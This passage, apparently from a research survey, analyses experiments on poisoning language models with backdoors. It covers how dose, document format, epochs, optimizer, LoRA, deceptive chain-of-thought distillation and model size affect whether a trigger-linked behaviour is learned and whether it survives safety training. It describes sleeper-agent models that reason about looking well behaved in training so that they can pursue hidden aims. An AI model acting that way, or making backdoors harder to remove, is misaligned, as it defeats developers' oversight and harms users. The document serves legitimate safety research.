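Cutting the dose by a factor of 200 lowered the final ASR from 20.0% to 1.4%. The trigger still had some effect at the lowest dose, since the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But 1.4% is only 14 of 1,000 prompts, and a prompt counted as a success if any of its 32 attempts succeeded. The per-attempt ASR was 0.07%.

The middle dose did worse than the lowest, which cannot be a real effect of dose. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise, because each row is a single training run. They also tested the same three models with the trigger at a random place in the request, and the final ASRs were 22.4%, 0.4% and 1.7%. The reversal appears in both tests, which suggests that it came from chance differences in how the two low-dose models trained rather than from an unlucky choice of prompts.

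Chance also affects the top row. Hu and colleagues trained three models at a dose of 0.1%, and their final ASRs ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, with an average of 10.5%. The sweep uses the highest, so a fairer summary is a fall from about 10% to about 1%. Even the weakest of the three models was well above both low-dose models, so the larger dose probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

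Smaller runs by Hu and colleagues add to the uncertainty. They gave each model an amount of text suited to its size and again trained one model per setting. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final ASR was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with the 0.8% in the table for 4 billion parameters. This fits neither the main experiments, in which ASR rose with model size, nor a simple effect of dose. In the main experiments, three models with 1.7 billion parameters received a dose of 0.1%, about ten times as many poisoned documents, and ended between 0.3% and 9.4%. The model in the smaller run had a stronger backdoor, even though it saw fewer poisoned documents and they made up a smaller share of its training data. With only one run, we can't tell whether chance matters as much as a tenfold change in dose or the smaller amount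 of clean text, 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, made a large difference.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish. In five runs across three model sizes, none of the models produced the command at any stage after pre-training. The two results are not a clean comparison of thresholds, because the new documents averaged 200 tokens and the gibberish documents averaged 1,680. The five models therefore saw about an eighth as much poisoned text. The sweep's 2,500-document dose is the nearest match to the gibberish dose in tokens, and a little of the backdoor survived at that dose.

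In these low-dose runs, an ASR of zero after SFT could mean that the model never learned the backdoor or that clean training removed it. A failed test before SFT would not settle which, because the model has not yet learned the test's chat format and may fail even if it has learned the link between trigger and command. The experiment therefore cannot separate the dose needed to learn the backdoor from the dose needed for it to survive SFT.

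### Equal doses, unequal backdoors

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were conversation records in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. These demonstrate the behaviour, as did the poisoned conversations that Zhang and colleagues used. The others were ordinary prose that states the association between trigger and command as a fact. The table gives the final ASR for both kinds at a dose of 0.1%, measured over 32 attempts in the 4-billion-parameter model and averaged over three runs.

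| Trigger | Documents that state the association | Documents that act it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

With the ordinary-text trigger, ASR across the three runs ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% for prose and from 1.4% to 5.9% for conversations. Random variation between runs, which is a problem for the dose sweep, cannot explain a gap that large. With the rare string, prose left a higher average ASR than conversations even at one two-hundredth of the dose (1.4%, against 0.0% for conversations at the full 0.1%). The dose alone, in whatever unit, therefore does not determine how strongly a backdoor is planted.

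Hu and colleagues suggest that poisoned conversations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations in SFT can overwrite, while prose teaches the model something it treats as knowledge and can apply in new situations. The safety training never contradicts that knowledge. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One rival explanation is that the model may have tied the behaviour to the wrong chat formats, since the poisoned conversations used 32 public formats and none was the one the developer later used. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish did survive a change of chat format, but producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than producing a specific command.

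The two sets of documents also differed in variety. Both covered the same number of topics, but Hu and colleagues used 50 styles for the prose and 20 for the conversations. That allows 500,000 combinations of topic and style for the prose and 200,000 for the conversations. The doses were equal shares of the text but contained different numbers of distinct documents. Having two and a half times as many combinations seems unlikely to account for the difference between 3.2% and 92.7%. To rule it out, researchers would have to give both kinds of document the same topics and styles and compare them again at several doses.

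## Epochs, training steps, learning rate and optimizer

Two models trained on the same poisoned examples can end up with backdoors of different strength, because training can vary in how many times it passes over the examples and how much each update changes the weights.

### From examples to updates

An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on a poisoned example. With N unique poisoned examples and E epochs,

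$$\text{exposures} = N \times E$$

How much each exposure does depends on the other settings. In plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, each update averages the gradient over a batch of B examples and moves the weights against it by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. If one poisoned example shifts the margin by κ per unit of learning rate, then as long as the backdoor is weak, insertion raises the margin by roughly

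$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\kappa\,\eta\,N E}{B}$$

Under this formula, a hundred examples used ten times each count the same as a thousand used once, and doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the dose. Batch size is in the denominator because one example has less influence on the average of a larger batch.

Real training departs from the formula. As the previous section explained, the push from each example shrinks as the model learns the backdoor answer, and repeated examples teach less than varied ones. In addition, most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative of it, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight w separately:

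$$\Delta w = -\,\eta\,\frac{\hat g}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here ĝ is a running average of that weight's gradient, v̂ is a running average of the gradient's square, and ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient doubles, the top and bottom of the fraction both double and the step stays the same. So with Adam, the learning rate largely determines the length of a step, and the balance between the poisoned and clean examples' gradients influences its direction.

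The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggest how far a higher learning rate can replace a larger dose. The researchers planted the German backdoor by fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples for one epoch with a batch size of 1. With OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier set to 1, it took 90 poisoned examples to push ASR above 80%. With the multiplier set to 16, it took 20. By the formula, the dose should have fallen to about 6, but the sixteenfold increase in learning rate cut the required dose only 4.5-fold. These figures are coarse because the doses went up in steps of ten. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lower learning rates also required more poisoned examples.

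The learning rate changes during most training runs, so the timing of the poisoned examples also matters. Souly and colleagues put all of them at the end of Llama's fine-tuning. The attack worked very well with 100 or more poisoned examples when the learning rate was constant. The same number of exposures was ineffective when the learning rate fell steadily through the run, because the last updates were so small.

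The amount of earlier training on harmless examples also mattered. When the poisoned examples came last, a model that had first trained on about 1,000 harmless examples needed fewer poisoned ones to learn the backdoor than a model that had first trained on about 10,000. So the number of exposures, learning rate and batch size together do not determine how strongly a model will learn a backdoor. The researchers have no good explanation for the difference.

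### Ten poisoned prompts and sixteen epochs

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, kept the poisoned data fixed and extended the training. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies feedback on each token. The feedback on a token v is

$$r(v) = \log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_\theta(v)$$

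where π_T(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to the token and π_θ(v) is the student's. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Developers can use this method to make a student safer, by choosing a teacher that refuses harmful requests. The teachers in this study did refuse them, but complied when the trigger was present.

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each dataset had 1,000 clean prompts and between 10 and 100 poisoned prompts, which contained the trigger. Before distillation, the 3-billion-parameter student complied with about a third of harmful requests, with or without the trigger. In the run with 10 poisoned prompts and a teacher of the same size, this student first learned to refuse nearly everything, and ASR was 2.4% at epoch 8. ASR then rose to 45% at epoch 12 and about 67% at epoch 16, while compliance without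 the trigger remained rare. In the equivalent run with the 7-billion-parameter student, ASR reached 27%, with most of the increase in the last two epochs.

When a larger teacher trained a smaller student with ten poisoned prompts, ASR was still near zero after 16 epochs in both pairs that Luo and colleagues trained for that long. With 30 poisoned prompts, the ASR of a 1.5-billion-parameter student of a 3-billion-parameter teacher rose from 0.8% at epoch 8 to 81% at epoch 16, so stopping at epoch 8 would have made 30 prompts look like too few.

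The results also show that the number of exposures alone doesn't determine ASR. The table pairs runs with similar numbers of exposures, calculated here as poisoned prompts times epochs.

| Teacher and student (Luo and colleagues) | Poisoned prompts | Epochs | Exposures | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion to 3 billion | 10 | 12 | 120 | 45% |
| 3 billion to 3 billion | 30 | 4 | 120 | 2% |
| 7 billion to 7 billion | 10 | 16 | 160 | 27% |
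| 7 billion to 7 billion | 30 | 6 | 180 | 2% |
| 3 billion to 1.5 billion | 30 | 16 | 480 | 81% |
| 3 billion to 1.5 billion | 70 | 8 | 560 | 40% |
| 7 billion to 3 billion | 50 | 16 | 800 | 87% |
| 7 billion to 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 800 | 52% |

In each pair, the run with fewer prompts and more epochs ended with the higher ASR, which suggests that prompt variety was not the main factor. Some other pairs with similar exposures ended with about the same ASR. A likely reason for the advantage of more epochs is that they also mean more training on the clean prompts. Clean examples compete with the poisoned ones in ordinary poisoning, but here they bring the student closer to a teacher that has the backdoor. The student also generates a new answer to each prompt in every epoch, so later epochs do not exactly repeat earlier ones. Both features are specific to on-policy distillation, so the advantage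 of extra epochs may not carry over to SFT. Individual figures are also noisy. With 50 poisoned prompts, the 7-billion-parameter student's ASR went from 48% to 34% to 83% in three consecutive epochs.

Luo and colleagues also looked for learning that did not yet show up in ASR. They measured how often the student's most probable next token matched the teacher's, at ten positions near the start of the teacher's answers to triggered prompts. In the run with 10 poisoned prompts, agreement rose gradually during the first eight epochs while ASR hardly moved, and then both rose faster. ASR is therefore insensitive to differences near 0% as well as near 100%.

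They attribute the delay to the teacher's feedback reaching only some tokens. In the main experiments, each update used feedback on only the 16 tokens that the student currently found most probable. If the first words of a harmful answer are not among them, the teacher cannot reward those words directly, and they can become more probable only through other changes to the student. The rise in agreement fits this explanation but does not prove it, since agreement would rise under almost any explanation in which the student learns from the teacher.

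The form of the feedback affected the speed of learning even when the prompts and epochs stayed the same. With 50 poisoned prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter student of the 3-billion-parameter teacher had an ASR of 91% at epoch 12. ASR was 19% with feedback only on the one token that the student had written, and 1% when Luo and colleagues also capped the size of the feedback. By epoch 16, the three figures were 96%, 80% and 20%, so the milder methods mostly delayed the backdoor.

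All of these results concern insertion. Luo and colleagues did no clean training after the distillation, so their results do not show whether backdoors learned over many epochs would survive clean training. An ASR of 67% corresponds to a margin of 0.7, which gives the backdoor little protection from later training.

### Poisoned examples that share a batch

Putting more poisoned examples in each batch also changes the number of updates that include them without changing the number of examples. Souly and colleagues did this with the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer's saved state. They resumed pre-training about halfway through, after 71,000 of 143,000 updates, and added examples of the German backdoor. They varied the share of examples in a poisoned batch that carried the backdoor (10%, 25%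 or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every update, every second update or every fifth update).

Each batch held 1,024 examples, so a poisoned batch had roughly 100, 260 or 510 poisoned ones. Denser batches required more poisoned examples in total but slightly fewer poisoned updates, so neither count alone explains the results. If only the number of examples mattered, a model would have needed one-fifth as many poisoned updates at the highest density as at the lowest. If only the number of updates mattered, it would have needed the same number of updates and five times as many examples. At a given density, the number of clean batches between poisoned ones made little difference.

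That is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that the number of separate updates matters. Examples in the same batch act on the same weights, so when they teach the same thing, many of them are redundant. Examples in a later batch act on weights that have already changed, so they can correct errors that remain after the earlier update. The researchers expect this effect to be unimportant in realistic attacks, where poisoned examples would rarely share a batch.

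Souly and colleagues produced the three backdoors described earlier, which decayed at different speeds, by poisoning the model with three mixtures of density and frequency until ASR levelled off near 100%. They then continued with clean pre-training for at least 1,700 updates. As they warn, three settings are too few to support a rule about density or frequency.

Each insertion phase lasted until ASR had levelled off, so the runs may also have differed in the total number of poisoned examples and updates. If so, the comparison varied several factors at once. It still shows that the way poisoned examples enter training can affect how a backdoor decays.

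A separate Pythia run inserted five fully poisoned batches about 1,000 updates before the end of pre-training. Over the remaining clean updates, ASR fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number, so each equal drop took longer than the last. However, the learning rate was at its lowest by then, so the clean updates were small. ASR on Pythia fell much faster when Souly and colleagues trained the model to answer German questions in English. It was almost zero within 250 updates, though this was the same harsh test they had used on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

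Batches full of poisoned examples also made the backdoor less precise. The model sometimes switched to German after text that resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected these mistakes quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

### The design of the Llama replication

The experiments so far either stop at insertion or compare too few cases to show much about survival. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* comes closer to testing how training intensity affects persistence. The researchers tried to replicate the hostile-sentence backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*.

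The researchers split into a red team, which planted the backdoor by updating all the weights of a Llama model, and a blue team, which then tried to remove it by SFT on ordinary questions. The form of this training closest to the SFT in *Sleeper Agents* used normal helpful answers written by a Qwen model. The blue team did not count a removal as successful if it substantially lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. Every backdoored model started with an ASR of 100%.

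Each training question gave two examples, one with the trigger and the hostile answer, and one with no trigger and a normal answer. Half of the unique examples in the table are therefore poisoned.

| Llama model | Optimizer | Chain-of-thought distillation | Output tokens | Unique examples | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | 136 million | 470,000 | 2,940 | 0.00002 |
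| 70 billion | Adam | No | 181 million | 470,000 | 3,641 | 0.00002 |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | 470,000 | 2,948 | 0.00002 |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | 127 million | 444,000 | 2,780 | 0.00003 |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | 37 million | 100,000 | 778 | 0.00003 |

The researchers packed about ten examples into each training sequence and used 16 sequences per update, or about 160 examples. At that rate, 2,940 steps cover 470,000 examples, which is one pass through the data. The undistilled examples had longer normal answers, and if slightly fewer of them fit into each sequence, the other step counts also match a single pass. The number of exposures in this experiment therefore appears to equal the number of unique examples, so a longer run also means a larger dose.

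These doses are far larger than those in most fine-tuning attacks. The smallest includes 50,000 poisoned examples and the largest about 235,000. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, the backdoors that disappeared under clean DPO were inserted with at most 180.

The token counts also exaggerate the differences because each hostile answer repeats its sentence between 30 and 100 times. Once the model has written the sentence a few times, continuing the pattern is easy, so the later repetitions probably teach it little about when to start writing it. The number of poisoned examples is a better guide to the dose here than the number of tokens.

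The last row of the table gives a reason not to treat steps or dose as a measure of durability across different models. That 8-billion-parameter model had less than a quarter as many examples as the other model of its size and little more than a quarter as many updates, yet its backdoor was the only one the blue team could not remove with any method it tried. This suggests that some other factor outweighed a fairly large difference in training, but it does not show that lighter training makes a backdoor last longer, because the two models also differed in distillation.

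The replication also started from a different kind of model. Hubinger and colleagues used a Claude model trained to be helpful but not harmless, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The replication team could not tell from the original paper which optimizer Hubinger's group had used.

### More insertion training from the same model

The Llama replication tested the effect of longer insertion on its three 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers took checkpoints of each model at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and at the end of insertion, then gave each checkpoint the SFT with normal helpful answers. More insertion training generally produced a more robust backdoor.

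This is better evidence than a comparison between studies, because the base model, behaviour, trigger and removal method stay the same within each series. It also supports the idea that a backdoor can keep getting stronger after ASR reaches its ceiling. But later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than the number of updates, as the table shows for the distilled model trained with Adam. The figures are calculated from the published settings, assuming that the learning rate rose linearly over the first tenth of the steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The last column is the sum of the learning rate over all steps so far, a rough measure of how far training could have moved the weights.

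| Checkpoint | Poisoned examples seen | Share of all steps | Share of summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 8,000 | 3% | 1% |
| 200 steps | 16,000 | 7% | 5% |
| 400 steps | 32,000 | 14% | 17% |
| 800 steps | 64,000 | 27% | 43% |
| 1,600 steps | 128,000 | 54% | 83% |
| 2,940 steps | 235,000 | 100% | 100% |

A model at step 1,600 has seen only about half of the poisoned examples but has received over four-fifths of the summed learning rate. If persistence depends mainly on how far the weights have moved, most of the gain should come before step 1,600. If it depends mainly on the number of different poisoned examples, the gain should continue to the end of training. The general trend reported fits both possibilities.

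Separating them would take a different experiment. Researchers could plant one backdoor with 235,000 poisoned examples seen once and another with 8,000 examples repeated about 29 times, using the same learning-rate schedule for both. If the two lasted equally long, repetition could make up for a small dose. That would matter for judging attacks, because an attacker can choose the poisoned examples but usually can't control the number of epochs.

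The sweep also starts too high to show the effect of small doses. By step 100 the model had already seen about 8,000 poisoned examples, more than 40 times the largest dose in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment. The relationship between dose and persistence may be steepest below 8,000 examples.

In several runs of the sweep, the backdoor faded and then came back, which the researchers call backdoor return. The training loss sometimes jumped when the return began. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers don't know what causes backdoor return and have found no way to predict it. This makes the sweep harder to interpret, because the ranking of two checkpoints could depend on the step at which clean training stops. A general trend across three models and six checkpoints is more trustworthy than the order of any two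 neighbouring checkpoints.

### The optimizer and the number of weights updated

The two distilled 70-billion-parameter models in the Llama table differ in almost nothing except the optimizer. Both trained on 470,000 examples at the same learning rate, one for 2,940 steps with Adam and the other for 2,948 with SOAP. Adam scales each weight's update separately. SOAP uses recent gradients to find directions in which the weights of a matrix tend to change together, and applies the same kind of scaling along those directions. In this run, it updated the directions every ten steps.

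SFT with normal helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the model trained with Adam but not from the one trained with SOAP. The researchers conclude only that SOAP "might" produce more robust backdoors, and they base this on one model per optimizer. A second pair of runs could easily come out differently, and the comparison provides no evidence that the result would extend to other behaviours or to smaller models.

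It is also unclear what the comparison held constant. The same learning rate can change the weights very differently under two optimizers, so SOAP may just have trained the backdoor in more strongly. In that case, a longer run with Adam might have had the same effect. Comparing the two models' loss on triggered outputs before removal would help test this explanation. The result could also depend on how well each model kept its general abilities during clean training, since the blue team had to remove the backdoor without damaging the model too much.

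Insertion can differ, too, in how much of the model it changes. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 64 adjusts about 524,000, or 3% as many. Later training might undo a backdoor more easily if it is confined to such a small addition.

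The replication gives weak evidence for this. Its researchers tested sleeper agents trained by three other people or groups, one of them with LoRA, and removed all three backdoors by ordinary SFT with little loss of ability. The same method mostly failed on their own fully fine-tuned models. But the models came from different sources, and the researchers identify only one of the three as a LoRA model, so LoRA cannot explain all of the difference.

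Souly and colleagues raise the same possibility for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably uses a method like LoRA, which would have put the German backdoor into relatively few weights and could explain why clean examples weakened it so quickly. But their Pythia results suggest this is not the full explanation. The Pythia backdoor came from resumed pre-training, which updates all the weights, and training the model to answer in English still brought its ASR almost to zero.

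Undisclosed training settings in commercial services also make dose measurements hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before it complied with triggered harmful requests. The researchers list LoRA, the learning rate and its schedule, and model size as possible reasons, but they cannot distinguish between them because OpenAI does not publish the details.

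## Distilling chain-of-thought reasoning into the backdoored model

*Sleeper Agents* reported that a backdoor lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that had reasoned about deception, even after the researchers deleted the reasoning. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found the opposite at both model sizes it tested. Distillation changes the training text in several ways, so either result could come from something other than the reasoning.

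### How researchers make distilled data

Hubinger and colleagues built three versions of the hostile-sentence backdoor. The ordinary version answers directly. The chain-of-thought version first writes in a scratchpad, hidden from the training process, where it reasons about appearing well behaved in training so that it can pursue another aim later. The distilled version is trained on the answers of a model that reasons this way, but writes no reasoning itself.

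Hubinger explained the purpose of the third version in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). A developer who can read a model's reasoning could catch an explicit plan to deceive, so his team wanted to know whether the behaviour could exist without such a plan. He considers the ordinary backdoor the closest match to an attacker poisoning training data, and the reasoning models closer to an AI system that deceives its developers for its own ends.

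The Llama replication made its distilled data in four steps:

1. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a prompt, laid out as earlier turns of a conversation, that led it to reason in a scratchpad before answering.
2. The model answered questions from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of training prompts.
3. The researchers deleted the scratchpads. They also threw out responses that had no scratchpad or that mentioned the hostile sentence.
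4. They used each remaining question twice, once without the trigger and with the model's answer, and once with the trigger and the hostile sentence repeated a random number of times.

For the undistilled data, a Llama 70B model wrote the normal answers under a basic system prompt. The researchers then built the triggered half exactly as in step 4. The hostile answers in both datasets were generated without reasoning, so distillation changed only the normal answers.

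### What deleted reasoning can leave behind

Let x be a prompt, z the reasoning and y the answer. The answers of a model that reasons first follow the distribution

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The distilled model trains on sampled answers y and never sees the reasoning z, so the reasoning can affect it only by changing which answers appear in the data. If the reasoning always ends in the same hostile sentence, the triggered answers carry no information about it, except perhaps in how often the sentence repeats. Insecure code could carry much more, because a model that has reasoned about avoiding detection might choose different vulnerabilities from one that has not.

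The effect could be real if answers shaped by one consistent goal teach the model something like that goal, which would be harder to remove with later training than a simple link between trigger and response. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger suggested that coherent reasoning keeps a large model directed at its goal, whereas in a small model the reasoning is extra material that training gradually removes. He presented this as his team's main hypothesis and said others were plausible.

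The evidence that the reasoning matters comes from models that still write it in a scratchpad. When researchers edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the date in the prompt. Nobody can run that test on a distilled model, which has no scratchpad to edit, so we can only guess whether it has absorbed a goal or just learned a response.

A simpler explanation is that distillation changes the amount of training text. In *Sleeper Agents*, the distilled data seems to have contained more copies of the hostile sentence per example than the ordinary data. If so, the distilled models received a larger dose in tokens, and the comparison can't separate the effect of dose from the effect of distilled reasoning.

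Extra copies may not help much, though, because later repetitions probably teach a model little about when to start the sentence. If the training loss is averaged over tokens, a long run of easy repetitions could even reduce the weight of the first few tokens. Varying the number of copies in undistilled data would test this.

### Results on Llama

The table gives the results for the four Llama models trained with Adam. The blue team used SFT on normal clean answers and on clean answers in the style of a pirate. "Removed" means the trigger stopped producing the hostile sentence and the model did not lose much general ability. The weights could still hold some trace of the backdoor.

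| Llama model | Distilled | SFT with normal answers | SFT with pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Not removed | Not removed |

The undistilled backdoor was more durable at both model sizes, but at each size only one removal method showed the difference. Pirate-style answers removed both 70-billion-parameter backdoors. At 8 billion parameters, normal answers removed neither backdoor, so the two would have looked equally durable if the blue team had tried only that method.

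### The 70-billion-parameter pair

These two models make the cleaner comparison. Both had 470,000 unique examples, the same optimizer and the same peak learning rate, and the blue team used the same SFT settings on both. But the undistilled model was trained more, on 181 million output tokens over 3,641 steps, compared with 136 million over 2,940 steps for the distilled model.

The published totals do not separate normal answers from hostile ones. Since the researchers built the hostile answers in the same way for both datasets, the extra 45 million tokens were probably in the 235,000 normal answers, which would add an average of about 190 tokens to each.

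Longer normal answers could still affect the backdoor. Fewer examples fit into each training sequence, so the undistilled model spread the same number of poisoned examples over 24% more updates, with about 65 per update instead of 80. The experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest this gives the backdoor a slight advantage, because poisoned examples that share an update are partly redundant. The undistilled model's summed learning rate was also about 24% higher, if both schedules had the same shape.

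Another consequence works in the opposite direction. The share of hostile text was about a quarter smaller among the undistilled tokens than among the distilled ones. If the loss was averaged over all output tokens, each poisoned example in the undistilled data had less influence on the update that contained it.

The extra updates seem too few to account for the result. In the earlier sketch of how the margin grows, doubling the poisoned training adds about 0.7 to an already large margin, and 24% more training adds about 0.2. That would raise an ASR of 50% after safety training to about 55%. The sketch is crude, especially for training with Adam, but the observed difference was much larger, since SFT mostly removed one backdoor but not the other.

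The content of the normal answers is harder to rule out as a confound. A model's answers after scratchpad reasoning may differ from its usual answers in tone, detail and format as well as length, which could change how far clean training has to move the weights. If one backdoored model's ordinary answers already resemble those in the clean data, its gradients on that data will be smaller and will do less incidental damage to the backdoor. Researchers could check this by comparing the two models' loss on the clean data before removal begins.

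This gap could also be due to chance, because there was only one insertion run of each kind. Hu and colleagues' three runs at a single dose ended far apart. Results might vary less here, where the behaviour and training pipeline are different, but we can't tell from one pair of models how much of the gap would remain with a different random seed.

### The 8-billion-parameter pair

Among the smaller models, the undistilled one kept its backdoor through later training that mostly removed the distilled one's. A larger dose cannot explain this, because the undistilled model was trained on 37 million output tokens over 778 steps, and the distilled model on 127 million over 2,780.

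The undistilled model faced at least as hard a test as the distilled one. The blue team trained a LoRA on each model with the same learning rate and batch size, and also tried updating all of the undistilled model's weights. At a higher learning rate, full updates on pirate-style answers reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

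The smaller model may already have gained most of what insertion training could give it by step 778. In later tests on 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, some of the same researchers found that training beyond a certain point did not make the backdoors more durable. If that was also true here, the difference in dose had little effect either way, and a modest difference between the two kinds of data could have decided the outcome. The result therefore doesn't show that the lack of distillation overcame a large deficit in training.

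Answer length is a confound here too. Judging by the averages, the undistilled model's normal answers were about 170 tokens longer, close to the 190-token difference in the larger pair. Because the model with longer normal answers had the more durable backdoor in both pairs, the agreement between the two sizes does not show that the missing reasoning made the backdoors more durable.

In the later tests on 15 backdoors, distillation again made the backdoors less durable on Llama-3.1-8B, across behaviours that included insults, refusals and answers in Spanish. This gives the direction of the result more support and makes it less likely that an accident in one training run explains the result for the smaller pair. The tests do not establish which feature of the distilled text was responsible.

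### Why the two studies might disagree

A difference between the studies can explain their conflicting results only if it affects distilled and undistilled backdoors unequally. Most of the differences could make every backdoor more or less durable without changing whether distillation helps.

The number of hostile sentences meets this condition. The Llama replication drew it from the same range, 30 to 100, for both kinds of data. If extra copies gave the distilled backdoors their advantage in *Sleeper Agents*, equal numbers would make the two kinds of backdoor equally durable. In the Llama results the undistilled backdoors were more durable, so some other factor must account for that difference.

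The starting model is a plausible explanation. Hubinger's group began with a model trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger suggested that his model had learned the deceptive policy as a kind of instruction, reasoned about how to carry it out and acted on that reasoning. The Llama models may have adopted such a policy less readily, and the one that wrote the distilled answers may have copied the form of the reasoning without its answers depending on it. There would then have been no consistent goal to distill. Repeating the comparison on a helpful-only Llama model would test this.

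Differences in capability between model families could also matter. Hubinger said that reasoning about deception made backdoors more durable only in the largest models, and made them less durable in the smallest. If both Llama models are below the capability level at which reasoning starts to help, the two studies do not conflict. This is difficult to test across families, because that level may depend on a model's training as well as its number of parameters.

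Switching the distilled 70-billion-parameter model from Adam to SOAP made about as much difference as leaving out distillation. But the experiment included no undistilled model trained with SOAP, so it can't show whether distillation would help or hurt with that optimizer.

The removal methods also differed. The replication used only SFT, with higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. Distilled backdoors might do relatively better under the reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents*, which updates a model on its own answers. The adversarial training results in that study can't show whether they would, because ASR stayed at 100% in the ordinary, chain-of-thought and distilled models, which hid any difference in strength.

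### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

Even an unconfounded advantage for distilled models would not show that deceptive reasoning caused it, because *Sleeper Agents* compared reasoning about deception with no reasoning. A model might gain as much from reasoning that states a neutral rule, such as giving one kind of answer when the trigger is present and another when it is absent.

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) poisoned the reasoning and left the prompts and answers clean, rather than deleting the reasoning and keeping the answers. Some of the resulting models' outputs followed the poisoned reasoning through to the answer, but in most the answer did not follow from the reasoning. The researchers suspect that this training weakened the written reasoning's influence on the answer.

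This result concerns whether a backdoor reaches the answer, not whether it survives safety training. It still weakens the assumption behind distillation, because a model trained only on answers can't learn from reasoning that didn't influence them. The scratchpad edits in *Sleeper Agents* are evidence that the reasoning did influence the answers in that study. The same may not be true of the replication's distilled data, because its training answers were either normal replies or a fixed hostile sentence.

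The missing experiment would vary the content of the reasoning while keeping the insertion dose fixed. Researchers could have one model answer the same questions after reasoning about deception, after reasoning about a neutral rule, and with no reasoning, then match the three datasets for answer length and number of poisoned examples. Inserting the backdoor several times with each dataset would show how much of any difference in results is due to chance. Insecure code would be a better backdoor behaviour to test than a hostile sentence, because the triggered answers could then differ according to the reasoning that produced them.

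## Model size

*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors persisted most in its largest models. If that holds generally, safety training will remove backdoors less well as developers build larger models. But the claim that larger models keep their backdoors better could mean any of three things:

- a larger model learns the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples;
- a larger model holds the backdoor more firmly after training on the same examples;
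- a larger model loses less of the backdoor during the same safety training.

Only the last of these is persistence in the strict sense, because the other two describe the model before safety training starts. The margin (the log-odds of the backdoor behaviour) makes the difference clear:

$$m_{\text{final}} = m_0(P, D) - \delta(P, R)$$

P is the number of parameters, D the dose and R the removal budget. The margin after insertion is m₀, and safety training reduces it by δ. Learning the backdoor faster or more strongly affects m₀, while resistance to safety training affects δ. If a study reports only the final ASR, readers can't distinguish a high m₀ from a low δ.

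### Learning from fewer examples

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence on learning in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. Two of the three kinds of poison had no trigger. One taught compliance with harmful requests and the other taught a political bias. Only the third was a backdoor, adapted from the insecure-code behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*.

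The researchers used an automatic grader to score each model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. They then fitted the increase in score to the logarithm of model size, comparing models within the same family and at the same dose. The last column of the table is calculated from their coefficients, assuming a natural logarithm and a score from 0 to 1.

| Poisoned behaviour (Bowen and colleagues) | Coefficient on log size | p-value | Extra score for a tenfold larger model |
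|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The evidence for an effect of size is weakest for the code backdoor, the only behaviour that is a backdoor. With a standard error of 0.016, the data are compatible with a moderate benefit from size or with none. The trend becomes statistically significant in every epoch but the first if the analysis leaves out Gemma 2, a family in which larger models seemed less susceptible. However, Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results. Their corrected estimate for the code backdoor after five epochs gives only a 64% probability that larger Gemma 2 models are less susceptible, so there is little reason to treat the family as a special case here.

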